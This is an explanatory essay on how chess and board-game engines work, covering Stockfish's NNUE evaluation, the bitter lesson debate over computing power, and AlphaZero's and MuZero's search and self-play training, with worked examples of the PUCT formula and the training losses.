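Most neural networks are far too slow for a program that evaluates millions of positions a second. NNUE is fast enough because each chess move changes only a few of its inputs. In its basic form, the network takes thousands of yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the White king is on g1 with a White knight on f3. If the knight moves to e5, that input switches off and another switches on. The large first layer is a sum over the active inputs, so the program subtracts the old input's contribution and adds the new one. It fully recalculates only the small layers that follow. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024)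 credits this incremental updating with making the network usable inside an alpha-beta search. When Stockfish's developers switched it off, speed fell by 46%, from about 1.29 million positions a second to 0.70 million, and the program lost about 68 Elo.

The developers trained the first networks to predict the score that a moderately deep search with the old handwritten formula would produce. The network could then estimate in one step what the program would otherwise have had to search for, and Maharaj and colleagues describe it as a kind of search depth multiplier. It was about twice as slow as the formula, but its evaluations were enough better that the program still played more strongly. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts the gain from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12, the first official release with NNUE, at roughly 130 Elo. The developers measured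 a gain of 174 to 217 Elo in their own very fast games, depending on the openings.

For a while Stockfish kept the old formula for lopsided positions. The developers removed it in Stockfish 16.1, so the program's evaluation of positions is now entirely learned.

### How strong Stockfish is now

Stockfish had two major releases in 2026. According to the developers, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo over version 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. (In a game pair, the engines play the same opening twice with colours reversed.) Its network has new inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 gained up to another 44 Elo over version 18 and won over three times as many game pairs as it lost. Its network added inputs for pairs of pawns. The developers also say Stockfish consistently finishes first in engine championships.

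*PAWN* (2026) gives a rating of 3692 for Stockfish 18 and an estimated 2747 for the original Stockfish. By the Elo formula, the original would average less than half a point per 100 games against version 18.

Ratings this high are a poor guide to how Stockfish would do against people. According to the FAQ, a human would have to score at least a handful of draws and wins before anyone could measure the difference. Even between engines, rating differences depend heavily on the test. Top engines draw almost every game from a balanced opening, so testers often start from positions that favour one side. In one-minute games, Stockfish 17 was 164 Elo stronger than Stockfish 14 from such unbalanced openings, but only 72 Elo stronger from a more balanced set.

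### The bitter lesson

One can accept all of this and still think that computing power explains most of a chess engine's strength. The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) gives the best-known version of this view in *The Bitter Lesson*, where he argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His first example is chess, where researchers spent decades trying to build human understanding of the game into their programs, then lost to a simpler approach based on massive, deep search.

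His explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as though the amount available to them were fixed. If it were fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. This knowledge does help at first, but the gains level off, and it can make the program too complicated to benefit from faster machines. Search and learning keep improving with more computation, so they eventually do better.

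Chess history offers considerable support for Sutton's pattern. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traced chess programs from 1957 to 2019, as their computing power grew about a hundred-millionfold. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. Stockfish's evaluation also fits the pattern closely. Programmers refined a handwritten formula for years before a network trained on large amounts of data replaced it. Recent versions were trained on hundreds of billions of positions.

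The 88% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because hardware and software both improved throughout those six decades. Programs with more computing power usually had better algorithms too, so a correlation with computing power will include much of the effect of the algorithms.

The physicist Michael Nielsen objects to Sutton's account of Deep Blue. The program evaluated positions using about 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge, so Nielsen considers it a hybrid. He guesses that a purely self-taught system would have lost badly to it in 1997. He adds that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so the claim gives little guidance about what will work in the meantime.

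### Old engines on new hardware

Running old and new engines on old and new machines separates the effects of hardware and software more directly. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post, slowed down Stockfish 8 to simulate older computers. It estimated that the program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer to reach that level in 1997. The post estimates that the newer algorithms are worth two to three orders of magnitude of computing power. Stockfish 8 dates from 2016 and had no neural network, so this gain came from selective search and a better handwritten evaluation. The conversion from modern processor speeds to those of the 1990s is rough, but a 50% error would hardly matter to a result this large.

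*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* ran the opposite test, giving Stockfish 3 from 2013 more computing power until it matched Stockfish 13 from 2021. It needed about 32 times as much. Good desktop processors became only about 8 times faster over the same period, which accounts for 30% to 50% of the gap between the engines, depending on which ratings are used, and software improvements account for the rest. All the games were short, at 30 seconds or less, so the split might differ at tournament speeds.

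*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014), written for the chess company ChessBase, describes a match that illustrates the same point. The engine Komodo 8 ran on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine of 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games is a tiny sample, and ChessBase was selling Komodo at the time, but if speed mattered most, a 50-fold handicap should have produced a very different score.

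Software has continued to improve since the arrival of NNUE. In ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well. In one-minute games, the developers estimate that it needs 16 times as long. They reached that figure by extrapolating, because Stockfish 14 was still losing with eight times as long, the largest time advantage they list.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a comparison less favourable to software, a 2013 review of chess, Go and several other fields by the researcher Katja Grace. Grace found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, and thought even these figures might be optimistic.

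None of these experiments refutes Sutton. The 2020 post says he argued that clever algorithms are worth a factor of two or less, but that figure does not appear in his essay. Sutton was writing about human knowledge of the subject, and he counted search and learning as ways of using computation. The experiments also leave out the computing power used to develop an engine. Stockfish's developers test changes over very many games and train the network on data from Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero. Some of the apparent gain from better software therefore comes from computation done in advance.

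People devised null-move pruning and late move reductions from their understanding of how chess searches behave, and these rules made each position searched add far more to an engine's playing strength. The experiments rule out the simpler idea that chess engines became superhuman mainly by examining more positions.

### What a doubling of speed is worth

The historical figure of 242 Elo for ten times the computing power is about 73 Elo per doubling. In Stockfish tests that changed only the thinking time, an older version gained 218 Elo from eight times as much thinking time in one-minute games, which is also 73 per doubling.

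Newer versions gain less from extra time, and the gain shrinks as the games get longer. When Stockfish 14 played Stockfish 17 from unbalanced openings, each doubling of Stockfish 14's time added about 60 Elo in ten-second games and about 40 in one-minute games. From more balanced openings, increasing its time from four times to eight times as long in one-minute games added only 12 Elo. Part of this decline comes from the Elo scale, on which differences shrink when nearly every game is a draw.

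Diminishing returns make it risky to convert Elo into speed with a fixed formula. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) treats a gain of E points as equivalent to running the software e^(E/143) times faster, or 99 Elo per doubling of speed. By that formula, the 164 Elo between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 would be worth a speed-up of about 3 times, but in the actual games even a speed-up of 8 times didn't close the gap.

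The same curve is very steep at the other end, where an engine has little time, so a modern program needs little speed to beat people. Zhukov, in *The future of computer chess*, quotes an estimate that Stockfish 17.1 becomes superhuman at around 100 positions a second. The estimate is rough and comes from a forum discussion, but even if it is a hundred times too low, Stockfish would need to search only one position for every 20,000 that Deep Blue searched.

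## AlphaZero: search guided by a neural network

Stockfish skips moves using rules that people devised. AlphaZero, a program from the British company DeepMind, learned which moves to skip by playing millions of games against itself. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish and beat it in two long matches, whose results were published in 2017 and 2018.

The method began with Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and nobody had written a good evaluation function for the game, so the approach that worked in chess had produced only weak Go programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the choice of moves and to evaluate positions. DeepMind trained them first on human games and then on games the program played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo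 Zero, learned without human games.

AlphaZero extended this approach to chess and shogi. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go. They gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and a few practical settings, such as a maximum game length, but no openings, piece values or human games. A later program, MuZero, also had to learn its own model of the game.

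### A network with two outputs

For chess, the network's input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8 like the board. Most mark where each kind of piece is now and where it was in the seven previous positions. The rest hold facts the board doesn't show, such as castling rights.

The network computes a policy and a value from this input. The policy gives a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The value, v, is a number that predicts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

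The value serves as an evaluation function. The policy determines which moves the program searches most, as move ordering and forward pruning do in Stockfish.

### One visit at a time

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead of alpha-beta. MCTS grows the tree one node at a time and returns most often to moves that look promising. The original form of MCTS evaluated a new position by playing random moves from it until the game ended. Chess programs that worked this way were much weaker than alpha-beta programs. AlphaZero replaces the random games with the network's estimate of the position's value.

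Each pass down the tree, or visit, has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each node until it reaches a move it hasn't tried.
2. **Expansion.** It plays that move and adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** The network gives the new position a value and gives each of its legal moves a probability, called a prior. If the game is already over, the program uses the actual result.
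4. **Backup.** The program goes back up the path, adding one to the visit count of each move on it and including the new value in that move's average. It flips the sign at every ply, because a position worth +0.4 to one player is worth −0.4 to the other.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because an average over a handful of visits may be a fluke.

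Strictly, each visit should finish before the next one starts, because its result affects where the next one goes. But neural network hardware is much faster when it evaluates many positions at once, so programs start several visits together and temporarily mark each path as if it had lost, which steers the other visits elsewhere. This reduces the quality of the search somewhat. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, found that running 16 visits together made searches of 1,000 visits about 11 times faster and lowered playing strength by around 45 Elo, which was within the margin of error. In searches of only 100 visits, the loss was about 235 Elo.

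### The PUCT rule

Selection depends on a formula called PUCT, short for "predictor upper confidence bound applied to trees". The score of a move is

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move, from the point of view of the player choosing it. P is the move's prior, n is its number of visits, and N is the number of visits to the position. The constant c sets how much the program explores.

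The first part of the formula favours moves that have turned out well. The second part favours moves to which the network gave a high prior probability and which the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as a move receives more visits. Suppose a position has three moves and has received 100 visits, and c is 1.5, the value Braun used.

| Move | P | n | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
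| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The program searches B next because B has a better average result than A and a larger exploration term. The network preferred A at first, and A has received most of the visits. C has the largest exploration term, but its average result is still too low for the program to choose it.

If the averages stayed where they are, B would get the next 29 visits before A got another. But if the search stopped now, the program would play A, which has the most visits, though more search could change that choice.

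### How a good move stays hidden

The same formula can keep a good move out of the search for a long time. Suppose a fourth move, D, has a prior of 0.001 and no visits, and unvisited moves start with Q = 0. After 100 visits to the position, D scores 1.5 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.015, far below the other moves. Until D is visited, its score grows in proportion to √N. If the leading score settles near 0.15, D reaches it when 0.0015√N = 0.15, which takes about 10,000 visits to the position.

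The search may then take much longer to visit D a second time. If D is a sacrifice and the network values the resulting position at −0.5, D's average drops to −0.5 and its exploration term halves. D would not match a score of 0.15 again until the position before the sacrifice had received about 750,000 visits.

Accounts differ on the starting value AlphaZero gave unvisited moves. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives it as 0, meaning a draw. But after DeepMind published more details, the project's developers concluded in *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) that AlphaZero had counted unvisited moves as losses. The confusion probably arose because AlphaZero's search measured values on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a loss and 0.5 is a draw.

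The developers also found that c was not a constant. It grew during the search, according to

c = 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)

With these settings, D would wait for about 51,000 visits, five times as long as in the simple example. (On the 0-to-1 scale, the leading score of 0.15 becomes 0.575.)

This delay hardly matters at the top of the tree, since AlphaZero made 51,000 visits in about a second. But a position several plies into a side line may receive only a few hundred visits in the entire search, too few for the program ever to try D there. If D were the opponent's only good reply, the program would still evaluate its own line as good.

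Leela Chess Zero, which is modelled on AlphaZero, had a milder version of this problem with Plaskett's puzzle. When Maharaj and colleagues gave Leela the corrected version of the puzzle, its network assigned a prior of 7.4% to the winning first move and 15.8% to a capture. After 60 million positions, Leela had devoted 92.5% of its search to the capture and 7.4% to the winning move, and it hadn't found the mate.

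When the researchers gave it the first move, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million. Leela therefore chose which positions to examine far more efficiently once it was searching the right move. In the original search, that move received 7.4% of the 60 million positions, or about 4.4 million, so Leela may have stopped only a little short of finding the mate. The value estimates, as well as the prior, steered the search away from the knight sacrifice, because it gains nothing until the mate itself.

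Like most of Stockfish's forward pruning, PUCT delays a neglected move without excluding it forever.

### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero starts with random network weights, so its first games are close to random. For each move in a training game, it makes 800 visits and records the share that went to each legal move. These shares are the search's own policy, π. When the game ends, the program labels every position with the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 for the player to move. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the loss

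l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

where p(a) is the probability that the network gave to move a, and the sum runs over all the moves.

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.4 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The second term penalises a policy that differs from the search's. In the three-move example, the search divided its visits 70%, 25% and 5%, while the network's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the term is 0.774. If the network matched the search exactly, the term would be 0.746, the lowest possible figure. The third term discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from fitting its training games too closely.

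The method works because the search plays better than the network alone. The network estimates how promising each move is, and the search tests those estimates by looking ahead at possible replies. Training moves the network's estimates towards the search's results, and the next search starts from the updated estimates. For chess, DeepMind ran this loop for 9 hours, generating 44 million games on 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours.

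During training, AlphaZero adds randomness so that it also learns about moves it currently rates poorly. It mixes random noise into the priors of the current position, giving the noise a weight of one quarter. In a position with 30 legal moves, this raises a prior of 0.001 to about 0.009 on average. Early in the game, it also picks moves at random, with probability proportional to their visit counts, instead of always playing the most visited one.

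Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, argue that AlphaZero explores too little. The training loop improves play only if the value estimates are accurate enough for the positions the search reaches. But every game starts from the same position and varies mainly in its opening moves, so training covers only a narrow range of later positions. Each full game also provides only one result to learn from. When they started some games from stored positions, their version needed fewer examples to learn Connect Four and Go on a small 9×9 board.

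Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, restarted games from the positions that the program had misjudged most. When they applied this to an already strong 9×9 Go program, its win rate against KataGo, a leading Go program, rose from 69.3% to 78.2%, while the same amount of ordinary self-play brought no improvement. The original program still had correctable errors that ordinary self-play no longer exposed.

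### Averages instead of minimax

Alpha-beta gives a position the value of its best line, while MCTS gives it the average value of the positions searched below it. Silver and colleagues thought averaging suited neural networks, whose evaluations are sometimes badly wrong. Alpha-beta uses minimax, which selects extreme values and so can carry the worst error to the top of the tree. In an average over many positions, the errors tend to cancel out.

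In sharp positions, averaging can take longer than minimax to reject a bad move. Suppose a move looks good against 29 of the opponent's 30 replies and loses to the other one. Minimax rates the move as bad as soon as the search finds the losing reply, while averaging still rates it as good until the search has visited that reply enough times to lower the average. The search will eventually do so because it selects the opponent's moves by the same rule, but a low prior on the losing reply makes this take longer.

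### The matches against Stockfish

In the 100-game match against Stockfish in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them with White, drew 72 and lost none. It searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggested that it made up the difference by concentrating on the most promising lines, a more human way of searching that they traced back to Shannon.

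Chess programmers objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. Both programs had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not spend longer on difficult decisions, as it normally would. It ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already analysed. At roughly 10 bytes per position, that is enough for about 100 million positions, which Stockfish could search in less than two seconds. It also had no opening book, and the version DeepMind used, Stockfish 8, was a year old.

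A larger test answered most of these complaints. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2018, reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and against a version with a strong opening book.

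The critics still had a point about the size of AlphaZero's advantage. It scored 64% in the first match, a lead of about 100 Elo, but 57.5% in the second, a lead of about 52 Elo, when Stockfish ran under roughly its usual conditions. The two matches also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those conditions.

The most telling result for selective search is that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, when it searched about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish searched. AlphaZero also won 91% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

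The number of positions searched doesn't show how much computation each program did, because each of AlphaZero's evaluations takes far more arithmetic than one of Stockfish's. The programs also ran on different hardware, with AlphaZero using four first-generation TPUs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, wrote that one such TPU is about as fast as a high-end graphics card, though the two designs are not directly comparable.

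Nobody outside DeepMind could repeat the matches, because the company did not release the program or its network. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, responded to this complaint in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (IanO, jp and matthewlai, 2018). He said that the program was too closely tied to Google's systems to release, and that the published algorithms mattered more than the code. AlphaZero's reported speed had also fallen from 80,000 positions a second in 2017 to 60,000 in 2018. Lai believed this was because the first figure came from the starting position alone, while the second covered all the moves in the games.

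### Learned evaluation in later engines

Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an independent reconstruction of AlphaZero, from the published description and donated the computing power to train it. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and 2020, and according to Maharaj and colleagues it has far surpassed the original AlphaZero. The method's strength therefore didn't depend on how DeepMind ran its matches or on the company's hardware.

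Stockfish adopted part of AlphaZero's approach with NNUE, a neural network that evaluates positions, and it has returned to the top of the engine championships. It has no policy network and still orders and prunes moves with handwritten rules.

This outcome qualifies two of DeepMind's arguments. The 2017 paper noted that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had never been able to compete with faster handwritten evaluation, which was true until NNUE made a network fast enough. The paper also argued that minimax would magnify a network's errors, but Stockfish evidently plays well with a network anyway. AlphaZero showed that superhuman chess doesn't require alpha-beta. Later engines suggest that it doesn't require MCTS either, and that a good learned evaluation can support more than one kind of selective search.

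### Exchanging training for search

AlphaZero can become stronger by training for longer or by searching more at each move. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how well one substitutes for the other in Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. An existing program plays it perfectly on boards of up to 9×9, which gave Jones a fixed standard to measure against.

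Jones trained about 200 networks of various sizes and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He then varied the search tree from 1 to 512 nodes on the 9×9 board. For each tenfold increase in training computation, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until it was down to a single node.

The rate at which search compute could replace training compute surprised him, because he had expected search to need less compute than training. He reasoned that a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions the program might encounter.

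Training more in order to search less saves compute overall only if the program will play enough. Let T be the compute used for training and S the total compute used for all later searches. Ten times the training with a fifteenth of the search uses 10T + S/15, which is less than T + S only if S is more than about 9.6 times T. Training less and searching more therefore uses less compute for someone who wants to play a single match, while extra training is the better choice for a program that millions of people will use.

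Jones's rate comes from a small board and small searches, and the figures differ for other games. In Hex, ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. Their results imply that the same increase adds about 220 Elo in either game, if the network is the right size for the amount of computation.

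Neumann and Gros also showed a tradeoff between network size and search during play. A larger network evaluates positions better but takes longer on each one, so the search makes fewer visits in a fixed time. When they held computation per move constant, strength rose steadily with network size only up to a point. They estimated that AlphaZero's network may have been up to a hundred times too small for the amount of training it received, if the pattern from these small games carries over to chess. They noted that a small network still has an advantage when playing time is limited.

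The best recent evidence from chess comes from Braun, whose program gained about 800 Elo from its first 100 visits per move, compared with playing the network's first choice, but only 137 when visits rose from 10,000 to 100,000. He also trained a second network, 13 times smaller, to imitate the first. The small network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 visits per move, and the large one reached 2,925 with 1,000, so 100 times as much search only roughly made up for the weaker network.

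### Whether training only moved the work

These results support an obvious objection to the comparison with Stockfish. AlphaZero searched very little during its games because it had already searched an enormous amount in training, and on this view it had done the work of a brute-force program in advance. Its chess training took 45,000 TPU-hours (5,000 chips for nine hours), which would have taken the four-TPU machine that played the matches about 15 months. Its Go training took roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, according to Tsai and colleagues.

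The objection is right about efficiency. Searching a thousandth as many positions per second doesn't mean that AlphaZero needed a thousandth of the total computation, and any fair estimate of that total has to include training.

It is much less convincing as an argument that AlphaZero came close to full optimisation. If the 44 million training games averaged 100 plies, then at 800 visits per move AlphaZero examined about 3.5 trillion positions in training. Stockfish examines that many in 14 hours at 70 million positions a second. Over the 100 games of the 2017 match, even at 40 moves a game, Stockfish would have examined nearly five times as many positions as AlphaZero did in all its training. The 3.5 trillion figure is about one in 10³² of the positions that can arise in chess.

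Through self-play, AlphaZero's network learned good general heuristics for which moves are worth examining and which positions tend to win, rather than a table of answers to look up. Nearly every position after the opening of a serious game is new, so the program had to apply these heuristics to positions it had never seen. Like Shannon's point counts, they have exceptions that nobody has listed.

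Training can also be done with much less hardware than AlphaZero's 5,000 TPUs. Braun trained his program from random weights in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. He estimates that training took about 100 billion visits, some 35 times fewer than AlphaZero's. With 100,000 visits per move, which takes under five seconds, the program scored 53% against Stockfish 13 searching 200,000 positions per move. That level of play is very probably beyond any human. The final training run cost $43.20 in rented hardware, not counting the experiments he needed to find the training method.

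## MuZero: planning with a learned model

AlphaZero learned which moves to examine and how to evaluate positions, but its programmers gave it the rules of the game. Many practical problems have no such rules. For example, nobody can write down exactly what will happen when a robot pushes a cup. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor at DeepMind, learns a model of what its actions lead to and uses that model to search. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games.

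AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out which position each move led to, which moves were legal there, and whether the game was over. MuZero's search uses a neural network for all of this, though the real game still supplies the current position, the legal moves in it and the final result. Deeper in the tree, the search can try illegal moves, but the network soon learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past checkmate, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

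### Three functions

MuZero's network has three parts.

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation (h) | The current board or screen, with recent history | A hidden state |
| Dynamics (g) | A hidden state and an action | The next hidden state and the immediate reward |
| Prediction (f) | A hidden state | A policy and a value |

A hidden state is a large array of numbers that replaces a position in the search tree. Suppose MuZero is choosing White's first move in chess.

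1. The representation function turns the board into a hidden state, s⁰. The prediction function gives s⁰ a policy and a value.
2. The program selects a move with the PUCT rule, as AlphaZero does. If the move is 1.e4, the dynamics function combines it with s⁰ to produce s¹.
3. The prediction function gives s¹ a policy and a value. The program adds s¹ to the tree and backs up the value.
4. A later visit might select 1.e4 again, followed by 1...e5. The program has stored s¹, so it only has to compute s² from s¹ and Black's reply.
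5. After 800 visits, the program chooses a move according to the visit counts. On its next turn it starts again from the real board.

After the first step, the search uses hidden states instead of board positions. Each new search starts from the real board, so errors in the hidden states don't carry over from one turn to the next.

Atari games also award points along the way, so the program adds the predicted rewards to the value at the end of the line. It discounts each further step by a factor of 0.997. If the model predicts rewards of 10 and 0 for two actions, and then a value of 50, the line is worth

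10 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 50 ≈ 59.7

### Training the model by unrolling it

MuZero trains on short sequences from games it has already played. The training program picks a position and the five actions that followed it. It computes a hidden state from that position only, then unrolls the model by applying the dynamics function once for each action.

The position and the five steps after it each give a policy, a value and, in Atari, a reward to compare with what happened in the game. The loss is

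l = Σ [reward error + value error + policy error] + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over steps 0 to 5 and the last term discourages large weights, as in AlphaZero. In board games, the targets for the policy and the value are the same as AlphaZero's: the visit shares from the search of the real position at that step, and the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the target for the value is the next ten rewards plus the search's own estimate of what follows.

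Training adjusts all three functions together. If the predicted value at the fifth step is wrong, the correction passes back through all five uses of the dynamics function to the representation function.

### A model that leaves things out

MuZero's model is trained to predict only rewards, values and policies, and nothing in the loss compares a hidden state with the real board or screen. The model can therefore ignore scenery that never affects the score. Each Atari frame MuZero receives contains 27,648 numbers, and predicting all of them would take a lot of capacity for little benefit.

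Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Given a policy and a function that assigns a value to every state, a model can be used to calculate, for each state, the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if every policy and function in the set yields the same result under both models, for every state.

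Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state X, worth 0, or state Y, worth 10. A model in which the action always leads to a third state, Z, worth 5, gives the right average value even though it is wrong about what happens. But if the player learns to handle X better, so that X is worth 6 while Z is still worth 5, the true average rises to 8 and the model's estimate is too low.

A model therefore has less freedom to be wrong if it has to work for more policies. Grimm and colleagues showed that, with S states and A actions, m independent policies and k independent value functions leave the acceptable models at most

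S(SA − mk)

degrees of freedom. With 100 states and 4 actions, one policy and one function leave up to 39,900. Four policies and 100 functions leave none, so only the true model remains.

MuZero's search is therefore approximate in two ways. Like AlphaZero's, it examines few continuations and estimates the rest. It also runs on a simplified version of the game.

### Results, and the effect of more search

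In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's rating when both made 800 visits per move, although its network did less computation per visit. In chess and shogi it reached about the same level as AlphaZero.

For Atari, DeepMind used a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. MuZero's median score over the 57 games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best program, which had no model and did not plan. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 games and trained on about half as many frames. It scored below the human tester in six games. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored no points, against the tester's 4,753, and in Skiing it did worse than random play. A player of Montezuma's Revenge must take a long series of correct actions before scoring any points, which probably left the model with almost no rewards to learn from.

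Longer searches improved MuZero's play much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but it matched AlphaZero, which used the true rules, in searches of up to ten seconds per move. In Atari, scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 visits. MuZero already did well there with a single visit, which means playing the policy's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the model was less accurate in Atari, and that by the end of training the policy had learned most of what search could add.

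### When planning helps

MuZero can play Atari games almost as well without search, which raises the question of what the search is for. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated three uses of search: producing the targets for training, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions in the final test. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and controlling simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is that of the full program.

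| Full search for training targets | Search for actions in training | Search in the final test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

(The versions without full search for targets still looked one step ahead.)

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it gave the network better moves to imitate and better games to learn from. Search in the final test made a large difference only in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging a double pendulum upright. During training, looking two steps ahead was enough for reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

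*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari scores without deep search. The program chooses actions directly from its policy and learns a model only because doing so improves the network.

How necessary planning appears depends heavily on which tasks are tested. Hamrick and colleagues thought that many popular test environments don't require much planning. Search had a large effect in Go, which does require it.

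### Where the model goes wrong

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the model directly. They trained 80 MuZero programs on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards the real tasks gave.

The predictions were very accurate one or two steps ahead but got worse with each further step, even for the program's usual behaviour. The researchers checked every possible sequence of four actions (eight in the pole task) from sampled positions. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the program was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also badly wrong about the better policies that the same programs learned later.

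This last result is a problem for planning, because search is meant to find a better policy than the program's current one. If the model undervalues that policy, a deeper search inside the model won't find it.

He and his colleagues then let the programs search without the policy's guidance, treating all actions as equally likely. This failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked somewhat in the pole task, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. With the policy's guidance, search did modestly better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but never did better in Breakout.

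These searches were weaker than MuZero's normal ones because the researchers replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model to isolate the model's contribution. The tasks are also far simpler than Go. But the experiments show that MuZero's policy also keeps the search among familiar moves, where the model is more reliable.

### What extra search can't repair

If AlphaZero neglects a good move, more visits will eventually correct the mistake, because the true rules lead to finished games with known results. But more search does not correct errors in MuZero's model. Suppose an unfamiliar move is worth 0.5, but every line the model generates from it evaluates to about −0.1. A thousand more visits would use the same dynamics function and only give a steadier average of about −0.1. With unlimited search, MuZero would find the best play in its model, which may differ from the best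 play in the game.

Extra search can even lower performance. A search favours the lines with the highest estimated values, and a larger search is more likely to find a line whose value the network overestimates. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of visits to 625, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number (between 10 and 50 in the tasks they tested).

In a more demanding test, they trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on mazes of a different kind. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 visits, after which scores fell sharply. Search with the real game's simulator helped more, and scores held up until 3,125 visits. Even then, the programs scored well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

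Scores fell even with a perfect simulator, so the model isn't the only source of error. The value estimates are also unreliable for unusual moves. Hamrick and colleagues showed this by replacing MCTS with a search that tried every action and ignored the policy. Scores collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has only five actions, trying each one and choosing the one with the highest estimated value was much worse than playing the policy's choice without any search.

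Only new experience can correct these errors. MuZero tends to play moves it overrates, so it gets bad results and learns from them. It rarely plays moves it underrates, and those errors can last much longer. The random noise in training games helps, but it can't cover every unusual line.

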